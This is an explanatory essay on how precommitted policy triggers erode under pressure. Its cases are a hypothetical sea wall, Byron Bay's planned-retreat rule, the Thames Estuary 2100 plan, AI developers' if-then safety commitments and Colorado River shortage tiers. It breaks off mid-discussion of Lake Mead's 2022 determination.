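# Erosion of precommitted triggers under commercial and political pressure

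## What a precommitted trigger is and how it can be undone

A precommitted trigger is a condition, set in advance, that should start a stated action when it occurs. For example, a coastal council may resolve to raise its sea wall once the sea has risen by a certain amount. A fishery agency may commit to cutting the catch once the stock falls below a certain size, and an artificial intelligence (AI) company may promise to withhold any model that could coach a novice through making a weapon. Planners call a plan built on such rules an adaptive plan. It allows people to delay a costly measure until there is evidence that it is needed, without leaving the decision entirely to whoever is in charge then.

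A precommitted trigger becomes hard to honor once its condition is met. The promised action is then a real expense, often for people who had no part in the promise, and the body that must order it can usually change the rule instead. It may do so because it has learned something new, or only because it wants to avoid the expense. Erosion is a trigger's loss of force without new evidence that would justify the change, and it is hard to distinguish from honest revision.

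### A sea wall in numbers

A hypothetical harbour town sits behind a sea wall. Its engineers have calculated that once the sea rises more than 50 cm above today's level, storms will come over the wall more often than the town's safety standard allows. The council would need 15 years to raise the wall: three for consultation, four for design and permits, two to find the money and six to build. The sea in the harbour is rising by 1 cm a year.

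| Part of the plan | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity that someone monitors | Sea level at the harbour gauge, relative to today |
| Threshold | The point at which the plan's objective fails | 50 cm |
| Prescribed response | The action that must follow | Raise the wall |
| Lead time | The time needed to carry out the response | 15 years |
| Trigger | The condition that starts the response | A reading of 35 cm |
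| Determination | The formal finding that the indicator has or has not reached the trigger | A council vote on the yearly gauge report |

The figure of 35 cm comes from a subtraction. In fifteen years the sea will rise another 15 cm while the town is still consulting, designing and building, so work has to begin no later than 50 − 15 = 35 cm. In general form:

trigger ≤ threshold − (rate of change × lead time)

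The sea reaches 35 cm in year 35, and the builders finish in year 50, just as the old wall stops being good enough, so there is no slack. If the council takes two years to decide, the latest safe trigger falls to 33 cm. If the sea speeds up to 1.5 cm a year, it will rise 22.5 cm during the lead time, and the trigger should drop to 27.5 cm. If the council still kept the trigger at 35 cm, it would have ten years to finish work that takes fifteen.

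When the gauge reads 35 cm, the wall still works and will keep working for another fifteen years. The council must nevertheless start spending large sums, based only on that reading and a subtraction.

Real lead times are messier than the town's. In their 2020 guidance for New Zealand councils, *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, Lawrence, Bell and colleagues count community engagement, costings, changes to land-use plans, hearings and land purchase as well as construction. A groyne may take little time, but moving a settlement back from the coast can take decades. They also put a signal before the trigger, so that a council can start talking to residents before it has to decide. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018) also uses a signal to warn and a trigger to start the change of course.

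What should happen when a trigger is reached is less settled. On a one-page diagram for residents, Otago Regional Council, also in New Zealand, defines a trigger as showing when it is time to change approach "or to consider a change in approach". Considering a change is a much weaker commitment than making one. Lawrence and colleagues want a review, with an audit and a report to the council and the community, before any decision to act. This sensibly guards against acting on a fluke, but it also gives opponents a scheduled occasion to reopen the question and uses up lead time.

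Chance readings are a serious problem, too. Lawrence and colleagues found that average sea level varies so much from year to year that it is an unreliable trigger on its own, and that a count of moderate floods over a set period works better. The problem is worse for rivers, where one huge flood, even the largest on record, does not show that the climate has altered the river. The person making a determination therefore nearly always has to judge whether a reading reflects a real change, and anyone who would prefer not to act can prolong that doubt for a long time.

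### Where the idea came from

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) traces adaptive planning to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments. A 1993 method called Assumption-Based Planning supplied signposts, the information a planner should track to see whether a plan still works. In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave added triggers in an approach they named adaptive policymaking. A trigger is a critical value of a signpost, beyond which the planner carries out a further action chosen beforehand.

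The 2013 paper joined this to a Dutch line of work with a more practical origin. A new generation of climate scenarios had forced the Netherlands to rework regulations and plans, and researchers wanted a method that depended less on any one set of scenarios. They began asking under what conditions a given measure would fail, instead of what the climate would be in a given year. They called that condition a tipping point (the threshold, in the terms of the table above). The date it is reached varies by scenario, and they called this the measure's sell-by date. A planner can then draw the available measures like a metro map, with a terminus where each one fails and transfer stations to the next. Haasnoot and colleagues add that a planner cannot carry out most measures on the sell-by date itself, so the plan has to allow for lead time.

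Haasnoot and colleagues used the IJsselmeer, a lake that is a main freshwater store for the Netherlands, as their worked example. They first judged that existing policy would suffice for about 30 years. Newer model results then indicated that their pathways matched a standard of one water shortage in 100 years, and that the same policy would last about 50 years under a standard of one in 10. The choice of target therefore changed the estimate by roughly 20 years. They also remark that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose. Without a definite target, planners have no definite threshold from which to subtract the lead time.

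The approach has spread widely since. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, started from 1,442 papers that cited the founding works and read 238 closely. They found that the method was moving from theory into practice, but that long-term planning and funding were still among the problems to solve.

In AI, the counterpart is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. In the main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has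 a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get this advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

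Several AI companies have written such promises into safety frameworks, documents that state which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

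Flood planners use "threshold" for the point of failure and set the trigger earlier, whereas safety frameworks usually use the word for the capability level that serves as the trigger. Karnofsky's nearest equivalent to lead time is a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous capability is near. Nobody can compute this buffer as the town computes its 15 cm, because there is no agreed scale for measuring how much capability rises each year. The decisive experiment would also involve making a weapon, so evaluators rely on easier substitute tests.

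Unlike the town, which cannot hold back the sea while it builds, a developer can stop work on its own model until the protections are ready. A promise to do so, called a pause commitment, can substitute for lead time that nobody knows how to measure. Because this promise cannot stop a competitor's model, Karnofsky suggests an escape clause, a written provision that lets the developer depart from the prescribed response under stated conditions, such as when a rival not bound by the commitment is close to building something more capable.

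Karnofsky thought that many of the tests and protections could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and that developers should then revise them. He also cautioned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies, in the long run, from racing toward large commercial opportunities. A later revision to a company's framework is, by itself, equally consistent with learning and with commercial pressure.

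### Why anyone binds themselves in advance

The standard explanation in economics is time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan available today can be one its maker will want to abandon later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so unless a law forbids it, they build houses and the government then protects them.

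Suppose houses on the plain are worth 20 more to their owners than houses elsewhere, floods would destroy 50 without levees, and levees would cost the public 30. The net value is 0 if the plain stays empty, 20 − 50 = −30 with houses but no levees, and 20 − 30 = −10 with both. Once the houses are standing, the government builds levees because −10 is better than −30. If people had believed in advance that it would refuse, they would have left the plain empty, for a net value of 0.

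Kydland and Prescott prove the point for two periods. Welfare S depends on policies π₁ and π₂ and on people's decisions x₁ and x₂, which follow response functions X₁ and X₂. People decide x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. A policymaker who arrives in period 2 treats x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The plan that is best from the outset has to include one more term on the left-hand side:

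∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

This term is the value of what people did beforehand because they expected the policy. By period 2 they have already acted, so a sensible policymaker drops the term. Kydland and Prescott attribute this to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers take into account how expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions. They stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future.

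The remedy is a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that set one course for all circumstances from rules that set different responses to different circumstances, and a trigger is the second kind.

In the harbour town, the promise to build at 35 cm has effects from the day the council makes it. Families stay, insurers go on writing policies, and residents who wanted a higher wall at once stop pressing for it. By year 35 the council has already had these benefits. Time inconsistency is only part of the problem, because the wall is still worth building in year 35. Short-sightedness also plays a part, since the council must pay then for a benefit that comes fifteen years later. New Zealand councils face election every three years, so a trigger set 35 years ahead has to last through eleven elections before it binds anyone. Lawrence and colleagues note that this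 election cycle encourages short-term decisions.

The philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster approached the problem through the story of Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his commands while the song lasts. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster lists passion, changes in preferences, and time inconsistency as things people may want to protect themselves from. They can do so by removing an option, penalizing or delaying it, or keeping themselves from learning that it exists. By these standards, a published trigger is a weak device, because the council can still refuse to build and the plan only makes refusal more embarrassing.

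Many writers have applied the Ulysses story to politics. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza, for whom kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Elster once thought of constitutions in much this way but came to doubt it. The preface credits his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected that people in politics never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster thinks Seip overstated the point, but now finds it closer to the truth than the older view that constitution-makers restrain themselves. Ulysses himself restrained others as well, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

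The people who adopt a trigger are seldom the people it will bind, so what looks like self-restraint may be one council restricting a later one. Ulysses stayed tied to the mast because his crew had tied the rope and could not hear the Sirens' song. A trigger lacks that outside enforcement when the body that adopted it can also repeal it. A council that adopted its trigger by a simple vote can repeal it by a simple vote, and a company can withdraw a framework it published itself.

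### Three forms of erosion

Redefinition means changing the trigger, the indicator or the prescribed response so that the rule requires less. For example, the council raises the trigger from 35 cm to 42 cm when the gauge is at 34 cm.

Delay means postponing the determination or the response, or never making the determination at all. For example, the gauge passes 35 cm, but the council postpones its vote until after the next election, and then until after the following one.

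Explaining away means accepting the reading but arguing that the rule, properly understood, does not apply to it. The council agrees that the gauge shows 36 cm but says that the plan was about a rising sea, and that 4 cm of the change came from the harbour sinking.

With a trigger of 42 cm, work starts in year 42 and ends in year 57, which leaves the town behind an inadequate wall for seven years. Postponing the vote twice, by three years each time, leaves it exposed for about six years. The water comes over the wall at 50 cm whatever the cause, so by not counting the 4 cm caused by the sinking harbour, the council has in effect moved its trigger to 39 cm without changing the text of the plan.

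They also leave different evidence. Redefinition leaves an old and a new text that anyone can compare. Delay may leave only a missing vote. Explaining away leaves an argument, which is effective because it often has some merit.

A council that uses an escape clause is still following its plan if it wrote the clause's conditions beforehand and they have been met. But if it adds such a clause or loosens the conditions when the gauge already reads 34 cm, it is redefining the trigger.

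### Telling erosion from updating

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares Elster's title, the political scientist Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer the answer is fairly easy, because everyone knows what the Sirens' song does to people. Unlike a man listening to the Sirens, a council in year 35 may well know more than the council of year 0 did, and a plan that barred it from using that knowledge would be a bad one. In adaptive policymaking, a trigger can set off a reassessment of the whole plan if its assumptions are clearly no longer valid. The shift in the IJsselmeer dates was an update of that kind.

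Erosion and updating can produce the same amendment to a plan, so telling them apart depends on the circumstances, including whether the change came before or after the reading neared the trigger. A council that moves its trigger while the gauge is still at 10 cm cannot be avoiding action that is already due. However, a late change is weaker evidence of erosion than it seems, because people study a problem most closely when it is near, and Lawrence and colleagues schedule their review for that moment.

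Loosening a trigger deserves most of the suspicion, since tightening one is rarely a way of escaping it. But some loosening is correct. If a new building method cut the town's construction time from six years to two, the lead time would fall to eleven years and the right trigger would rise to 39 cm.

Who gained from the change also matters. If it lets the people who voted for it avoid a tax rise before an election, or lets a company sell a product it would otherwise have withheld, their reasons deserve closer scrutiny. The gain alone proves little, because almost every change to a burdensome rule helps somebody, and people are sometimes right about a change that benefits them.

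A more probing test is whether the same evidence would have led to the same change if the reading had gone the other way. Suppose technicians find a fault in the gauge that makes the last two years of data unreliable, with no sign of which way the error runs. The readings are above 35 cm, and the council discards them. The test is whether it would also have discarded readings well below 35 cm. Nobody can observe what it would have done, but a record of how it handled earlier faults would help. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* tries a related exercise for AI. It imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, argues that models have since met or nearly met their conditions, and concludes that companies should pause. The exercise is useful for noticing how far expectations have drifted, but it is weak evidence of erosion because the author chose the 2020 conditions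 afterwards, knowing what models could do by then.

The last question is whether those responsible disclosed the change. A revision is silent if it materially changes a published commitment and the author's own account of the revision does not identify that change. Silence suggests that someone expected objections, although it can also result from careless drafting. A council may also abandon its trigger openly and still have no good reason for doing so.

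No single question settles a case. Suppose the council, with the gauge at 34 cm, raises its trigger from 35 cm to 39 cm, announces the change and cites the faster building method. The timing, the direction and the money saved all suggest erosion. The disclosure and the arithmetic (50 − 11 = 39) suggest updating. If the council had raised the trigger to 42 cm on the same evidence, the new method would account for four of the seven centimetres, and the council would still need a reason for the other three.

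## Two coastal plans: Byron Bay and the Thames Estuary

Since 1988, Byron Shire Council in New South Wales, Australia, has had a trigger for moving houses away from the sea. By 2011 the sea had come within 20 metres of 17 buildings on one beach, yet the council knew of none that had moved under the rule. In 2016 it agreed to leave the owners' rock walls standing. On the Thames, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviewed its plan for the estuary and brought one of the main deadlines forward by 15 years. Byron's apparent failure and the Thames plan's apparent success are hard to compare, because Byron's trigger came due, while the first big Thames deadline is still 14 years away.

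### The rule at Byron Bay

Belongil is a beach northwest of Byron Bay's town centre. In 1978 the state's Public Works Department studied how far the sea might advance there, and in 1988 the council based a policy it called planned retreat on that study. The council would keep approving houses near the beach, provided that they could be removed when the sea got close. In *Byron Shire Council v Vaughan, Vaughan v Byron Shire Council* (2009), a case in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, a council officer explained that the policy let owners use the land until the danger arrived, when they would have to stop living on it.

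The indicator is the distance between a building and the erosion escarpment, the small cliff that waves cut into the front of a dune. CoastAdapt's *Byron Shire Council*, by the council's Catherine Knight, gives a trigger distance of 20 metres in the strip nearest the sea, which a single severe storm could wash away. The distance is 50 metres in the two strips behind it, which the council expected the sea to reach within 50 and 100 years respectively.

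Byron Shire Council's *Coastal Erosion Lands* (2011), a later version of the rule, limits a new house in the front strip to three modules, each weighing no more than five tonnes with its towing gear. The owner must show that three people with one four-wheel-drive could remove the whole house within 12 hours, without mains electricity. In the strips further back, the council's permission for the building ends once the escarpment comes within 50 metres, and "the owner of the land must then remove that building." A restriction on the land title binds later buyers to this condition. Owners may not use rock or concrete to protect the beach.

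On paper this is a strong trigger. The lead time in the front strip is half a day, and further back the permission lapses without a council vote. But the rule has gaps. The council's works director decides where the escarpment is "from time to time", with no fixed schedule. The conditions apply only to what the council has approved since 1988. The rule provides no compensation for owners and no procedure for dealing with one who stays.

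In 2011 the council surveyed the escarpment and measured how far each building stood from it. According to CoastAdapt, Belongil had 28 beachfront properties. Nine had new buildings that were wholly subject to the retreat conditions, and seven had conditions only on an addition, such as a games room or verandah. The other 12 had no conditions because nobody had formally redeveloped them since 1988. Of the 17 buildings within 20 metres of the escarpment, 13 were within 10 metres.

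The audit found that eight properties, half of those with conditions, "may have triggered" them. As far as the council knew, nobody had moved any of the buildings concerned. The word "may" is odd, because the council had just measured the distances. Knight reports that the council told owners how far they were from the edge, but mentions no finding that any permission had ended. This is a clear case of delay, because the council had the measurements and never determined whether the conditions had been triggered.

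The 12 older properties were another difficulty, because a family in a house approved in 1995 would have had to leave while neighbours in an older house just as close to the sea stayed.

### The storm of May 2009

By then the council had already made its policy less clear. In 2001 it gave itself permission to build an interim sandbag wall at Belongil, partly on land belonging to John and Anne Vaughan. Storm waves and peak spring tides largely destroyed that wall between 23 and 25 May 2009. A coastal scientist engaged by the Vaughans reported that the edge of the dune had moved inland by more than five metres, which is over a quarter of the 20-metre margin.

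The Vaughans' contractor unloaded large rocks nearby to place in front of their land, and the council went to court to stop the work. Justice Nicola Pain granted a temporary injunction on 29 May. A state coastal engineer had accepted that the rocks would probably protect the Vaughans' property, but he expected them to end public access to the beach and worsen erosion further along the spit. Justice Pain read the evidence of the Vaughans' own expert as support for the view that a wall in front of one property would damage others.

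The two sides then settled. The council let the Vaughans rebuild the wall with sand and large fabric bags instead of rock, and the court lifted the injunction (Climate Litigation Database, *Byron Shire Council v. Vaughan; Vaughan v. Byron Shire Council*).

Pain did not have to decide whether any house had to be removed. The council cited planned retreat only as a reason to refuse the rocks. It had opposed one kind of wall to protect the beach, which is much easier than ordering somebody out of a home, and had accepted another wall in its place.

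### The owners' case

In 2010 a group of 14 owners, including the Vaughans, sued the council for negligence and nuisance. Their argument is set out in *Ralph Lauren 57 v Byron Shire Council* (2016), a preliminary ruling by the Supreme Court of New South Wales named after one owner's company. During the 1960s and 1970s the council had built an artificial headland with a rock seawall at Jonson Street, in the town. The owners alleged that this structure had caused the erosion at Belongil, and that the council therefore had a duty to protect them from it. They wanted damages for the fall in their properties' value and, in some cases, for the cost of protecting the properties. The Echo, a local newspaper, put the claim at A$100 million in *Planned retreat defendable, say Byron council staff* (2016).

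This was a serious argument. The Vaughans' scientist had testified that the headland interrupted the movement of sand along the coast and left the beach short of it. The council had relied on the same mechanism in its own case against the Vaughans' rocks, arguing that a hard structure in one place worsens erosion further along. If the owners were right, the council was asking them to give up their homes without compensation because of damage it had caused.

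A 2004 study for the council had ranked adding sand to the beach first and planned retreat second. The owners also alleged that the council nevertheless told its coastal advisory committee in 2006 that it had already settled on retreat, then disbanded the committee in 2008. They objected that the council planned to keep maintaining the Jonson Street wall, which shelters the town, while preventing them from building their own walls. They said they had offered to help pay for protection. These were allegations in a lawsuit, and no court ever ruled on them.

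But studies from 2000 and 2013 had found that Belongil was receding over the long term and that sea-level rise would make this worse. Anyone who had bought after 1988 could also have known about the rule. Voice of Byron's *Most Effective Solutions to Bay Erosion Ignored* notes that, under the policy, buyers were supposed to learn of the risk before they bought.

UNSW Water Research Laboratory's *Coastal hazard management study Byron Bay embayment* considered a form of retreat in which people who had bought before 1988 would receive public money for their losses and people who had bought later would bear their own. This seems a fair way to split the cost, although it would not have satisfied later buyers who blamed the headland rather than the sea for their losses. The council's actual rule compensated neither group.

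The lawsuit also made it riskier for the council to pursue retreat at all. In May 2010, 22 years after the rule began, the council had adopted a draft coastal plan. By the owners' account, the council would develop a policy for enforcing retreat under that plan. It withdrew the draft in March 2011. The owners alleged that it did so because of their claims and because it feared for its insurance cover. Justice Pain gives a different but compatible reason in a later survey of the litigation, *Current environmental challenges in the Land and Environment Court* (2019): the council intended to write a new plan that took account of an amended law.

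In March 2016 the Supreme Court refused to strike out the parts of the claim that attacked planned retreat, and it let the owners add to the claim. They could now argue at trial that the council had breached its duty merely by continuing to consider retreat as an option. The judge did not rule on whether they were right, but a council officer deciding whether to send the first removal order would have had to consider the risk that a court would agree with them.

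### The settlement and the walls

The council's own rules barred owners from protecting the beach with rock. In October 2014, however, councillors rejected a proposal to wait until the council had finished its coastal plan. They then voted to build an "interim" rock wall at Belongil against the advice of the state's Office of Environment and Heritage (Dobney 2014, The Echo). An environmental group sued over the lack of a proper environmental assessment, but *Byron council defeats Belongil rock wall injunction* (Lovejoy 2015) reported that the court declined to stop construction.

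New evidence could have justified the change of course, and the council's consultants had compared the options and found rock walls more cost-effective than retreat. *Rock wall hits brick wall* (The Echo, 2016) reports that the state office criticised the analysis, not for the first time, and indicated that it would reject the council's draft coastal plan. The Echo was openly critical of the walls, but it quoted the state's written review directly.

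The council's staff were not persuaded either. In a conference paper that The Echo described in July 2016, Knight reported that between 1989 and 2006 landowners had repeatedly taken the council to court over planned retreat and lost every time. In a closed meeting that same month, councillors authorised their lawyers to settle.

Under the August 2016 settlement, the owners received A$2.75 million, less than 3 percent of the sum they had reportedly claimed, and kept their walls. The right to keep the walls was probably worth more to them than the money. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ralph Lauren 57 v. Byron Shire Council*, the council may not remove the existing rock, concrete and rubble unless the owners agree. Owners who wanted to add to it had one year to apply, and after that they could propose further work only after 20 years. The council admitted no liability, and its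 insurer handled the case. Voice of Byron's *Belongil Litigation Against Council Resolved* reported the council's assurance that ratepayers had not contributed.

However, it was worth less to the owners than they had hoped. The Fifth Estate's *Private property owners lose epic Byron Bay seawall case* reports that three of them applied to repair their failing walls with 900 tonnes of rock along 120 metres of beach. The Land and Environment Court refused in late 2018, so the owners may keep the walls but may not properly repair them. Pain recounts that the walls had been built without permission before 2000, largely on public land. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that the repaired walls would limit public access to the beach, and that giving these owners permission would make it hard to refuse others.

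In July 2018, a few months before that ruling, the council tried to move ahead by submitting a coastal plan that left out the Belongil spit. State officials declined to recommend it for certification, citing "considerable legal uncertainty", and advised the council to plan for the whole bay instead. The Echo (2019) reported that the mayor blamed lobbying by Belongil owners. Thirty years after the council adopted planned retreat, it had neither moved the houses nor secured a lasting way to protect them.

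Byron Bay's trigger eroded first through delay and then through a change in the response, from removing houses to defending them. The owners' best argument does not make that change an honest update, because the Jonson Street headland was already there when the council adopted the rule in 1988. The argument does suggest that the rule was unfair to some owners from the start, which would have been a good reason to amend it openly and pay compensation.

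### The Thames plan and its dates

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency first published in 2012, covers about 330 kilometres of flood defences protecting 1.42 million people. Their centrepiece is the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in east London. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks these indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

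The trigger for raising the walls upriver of the barrier, toward central London, depends on those closures. The agency shuts the gates when a tide threatens to come over the upriver walls. As the sea rises, it will have to do so more often, eventually for ordinary high tides. Every closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, and a poorly maintained barrier might not close when London needs it. The agency therefore set a limit of an average of 50 closures a year. With higher walls upriver, it can let higher tides through and close the gates less often.

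The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the first ten-year review, shows that closures were still far below that limit. The barrier had closed almost 200 times in nearly 40 years, about five times a year, with no statistically significant increase. It did close 50 times in the stormy year to mid-2014, but the limit applies to the long-run average.

The agency projects when closures will reach the limit and uses that projection to set a deadline for the higher walls, rather than waiting for closures to rise. The plan also fixes how high the defences must go at each stage, so a review changes only the date. This restriction is useful because nobody can quietly settle for a lower wall during a routine update.

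The updated plan, published in April 2023, brought forward the date for raising the upriver defences from 2065 to 2050 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*; London Climate Change Partnership, *Tackling tidal flood risk*, 2023).

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downriver of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upriver of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
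| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The last two rows concern lead time. The old plan left 20 years between choosing a design and having it in operation, and the new one leaves 30.

In a press release, the Environment Agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. The rise has accelerated at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, where it averaged about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onward. However, the London Climate Change Partnership points out that the 2012 plan had anticipated roughly that rate. The monitoring report had given two other reasons to expect an earlier upriver date. The agency had switched to the highest sea-level scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, and it had found that today's high spring tides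 start from a higher level than it had assumed.

Downriver, the agency found that it had set the starting level too high for the rare storm tides that the defences there have to withstand. Taken alone, this might have allowed a later deadline than 2040, and a body looking for an excuse to postpone expensive work would probably have used it. The agency also had other studies to consider, and it kept the date.

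### Money and delivery on the Thames

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the work will cost about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100. The estimate has risen by around 50 percent since 2012 because of inflation, faster deterioration of the defences and a better understanding of what is there. The government's flood grants will not cover the full cost, and they require the agency to collect contributions from those who benefit, such as businesses, landowners and infrastructure companies. In 2023 the agency promised a strategy for closing the funding gap by 2025.

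The agency inspects more than 3,000 fixed defences but maintains only 12 percent of them, or 39 percent by length. Other organisations and landowners maintain the rest, including most of those along the upriver stretch, so when the agency brought the upriver date forward by 15 years, it was mostly setting a deadline for them. An 1879 law lets the agency repair neglected defences in London and charge the owner, but it has no such express power outside London.

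Delivery so far is mixed. The agency published the update some months after its planned date of 2022. In 2021, 97.5 percent of the defences were in the required condition, down from 98.6 percent at the five-year review and just below the 98 percent target. About 75 walls and embankments needed work. The agency has also admitted that it underestimated how long it would take to plan the downriver defences, which it now puts at 10 to 15 years instead of five. None of this amounts to a missed trigger, but it will make the earlier dates harder to meet.

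### Explaining the contrast

The Thames plan scheduled regular reviews, while Byron's council measured its escarpment "from time to time". Regular reviews probably explain why the upriver date moved, because the agency had to reconsider its projections anyway and had a published date to compare them with. The lack of them explains less about Byron, where the council learned from its 2011 audit that up to eight properties might have reached their trigger, and no action followed.

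Funding is a weaker explanation, because neither plan had secured it. The Thames plan needs billions of pounds that nobody has yet promised. Byron's response would have cost the council little directly, because the rule made owners remove their own buildings. This was a problem because the owners, who had to bear the cost instead, had lawyers.

The most important difference seems to be who loses property. On the Thames, the response protects homes, and many people will share the cost over decades. At Belongil, the response would have taken homes from a few beachfront owners, while the benefit, a public beach, was shared among everyone who uses it. The owners therefore had much more reason to fight than the beachgoers did.

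The owners' incentives also changed over time, much as Kydland and Prescott described for houses on a flood plain. When an owner applied to build, promising to leave one day was an easy way to get permission, and someone made that promise at 16 properties. Once the sea arrived, the owner had already benefited from the promise and could only lose by keeping it. Compensation would have reduced that loss. Without it, an owner who moved out gave up the site for nothing, while one who sued might win damages and keep the wall.

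Some planners avoid this fight by attaching a milder response to the trigger. Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *Triggers*, a 2018 brief on coastal planning in California, observes that local communities often hesitate to adopt policies that seem too burdensome to property owners. Its Californian example is Pacific Grove, a city on Monterey Bay, whose draft plan would require site-specific hazard studies in vulnerable places after a year in which the sea averaged more than three inches above a set baseline. This trigger may well hold, largely because its consequences are so small that few owners would sue. But a study does not move any houses, and the brief warns that delaying measures such as removing seawalls can allow more damage to the coast and raise the eventual cost.

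The type of decision-maker may have mattered too. Byron's councillors answer to local voters, and owners could address them in person, as John Vaughan did before the 2014 vote on the rock wall. The Environment Agency is a national body with a technical staff. But New South Wales also had a state office that could resist local pressure, and it objected to the rock wall and to the analysis behind the council's plan. Its objections helped prevent a permanent commitment to walls, but they did not get any houses moved.

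The largest difference between the two cases is that the Thames plan has not yet required much of anyone. In 2023 the agency changed a date in a document, and most of the resulting spending falls in the 2030s and 2040s. A fair comparison with Byron would require a year in which the agency had to send large bills to riverside owners or take land for a higher wall. The downriver defences will give the first indication of how that might go. If they take 10 to 15 years to plan and must be ready by 2040, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030, or earlier once construction time is included.

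## Shortage levels on the Colorado River in 2022

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Most of its stored water sits in two reservoirs, Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. Arizona, California and Nevada, known as the Lower Basin states, depend on releases from Lake Mead. Since 2007 a fixed schedule has tied cuts in their allocations to the lake's level. Unlike Byron's rule, the schedule has taken effect when its conditions were met. But in August 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, based the next year's cuts on a level almost seven feet higher than it expected the lake to reach.

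### How Lake Mead's level sets the cuts

Every August, Reclamation publishes a forecast called the 24-Month Study. Its projection of Lake Mead's level on 1 January determines the cuts for the next calendar year, so cities and farmers have more than four months to prepare. Water managers measure water in acre-feet. One acre-foot is enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.

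The Department of the Interior, to which Reclamation belongs, adopted the original schedule in its 2007 guidelines. These imposed cuts on Arizona and Nevada at 1,075, 1,050 and 1,025 feet above sea level. In 2019 the states tightened the schedule with a drought contingency plan, which added contributions starting at 1,090 feet and included California for the first time. The table shows the combined cuts and contributions in acre-feet a year.

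| Projected level on 1 January | Arizona | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 ft (Tier 0) | 192,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 ft (Tier 1) | 512,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 ft (Tier 2a) | 592,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 1,040 to 1,045 ft (Tier 2b) | 640,000 | 27,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,040 ft (Tier 2b) | 640,000 | 27,000 | 250,000 to 350,000 |
| Below 1,025 ft (Tier 3) | 720,000 | 30,000 | 350,000 |

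California is the last to face cuts because Arizona accepted a lower priority in 1968 in return for Congress's approval of the Central Arizona Project, the canal that carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson. California therefore made a real concession in 2019 when it promised to contribute water if Lake Mead fell to 1,045 feet. The contributions under the 2019 plan are somewhat milder than the 2007 cuts, because a state leaves the water in the lake and may recover some of it if the lake refills.

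The schedule passed its first serious test in August 2021, when Reclamation projected that Lake Mead would fall below 1,075 feet and declared a Tier 1 shortage. JD Supra (2021) reported that Arizona would lose 512,000 of its 2.8 million acre-feet, and that farmers in Pinal County would bear much of the loss. According to Courthouse News, the same forecast showed that the lake could fall below 1,050 feet by November 2022 and to 1,038 feet by July 2023, low enough for California to owe water. The states therefore had more than a year's notice that California might have to contribute for the first time.

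### Two readings for January 2023

Lake Powell was also low. At the end of April 2022 its surface stood at about 3,523 feet, only 33 feet above the lowest level at which Glen Canyon Dam can generate electricity. Below that level, the dam can release water only through a lower set of outlets, which Reclamation doubts would withstand long use. In early May, Interior therefore cut the year's release from 7.48 million acre-feet to 7.00 million, which kept 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell that would otherwise have gone to Lake Mead.

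In slides from August 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation (2022) said that the hold-back "will not impact future operating tier determinations" and that it would treat the water "as if" Lake Mead had received it. The effect on the cuts can be calculated from the tables in the Bureau of Reclamation's *August 2022 24-Month Study* (2022).

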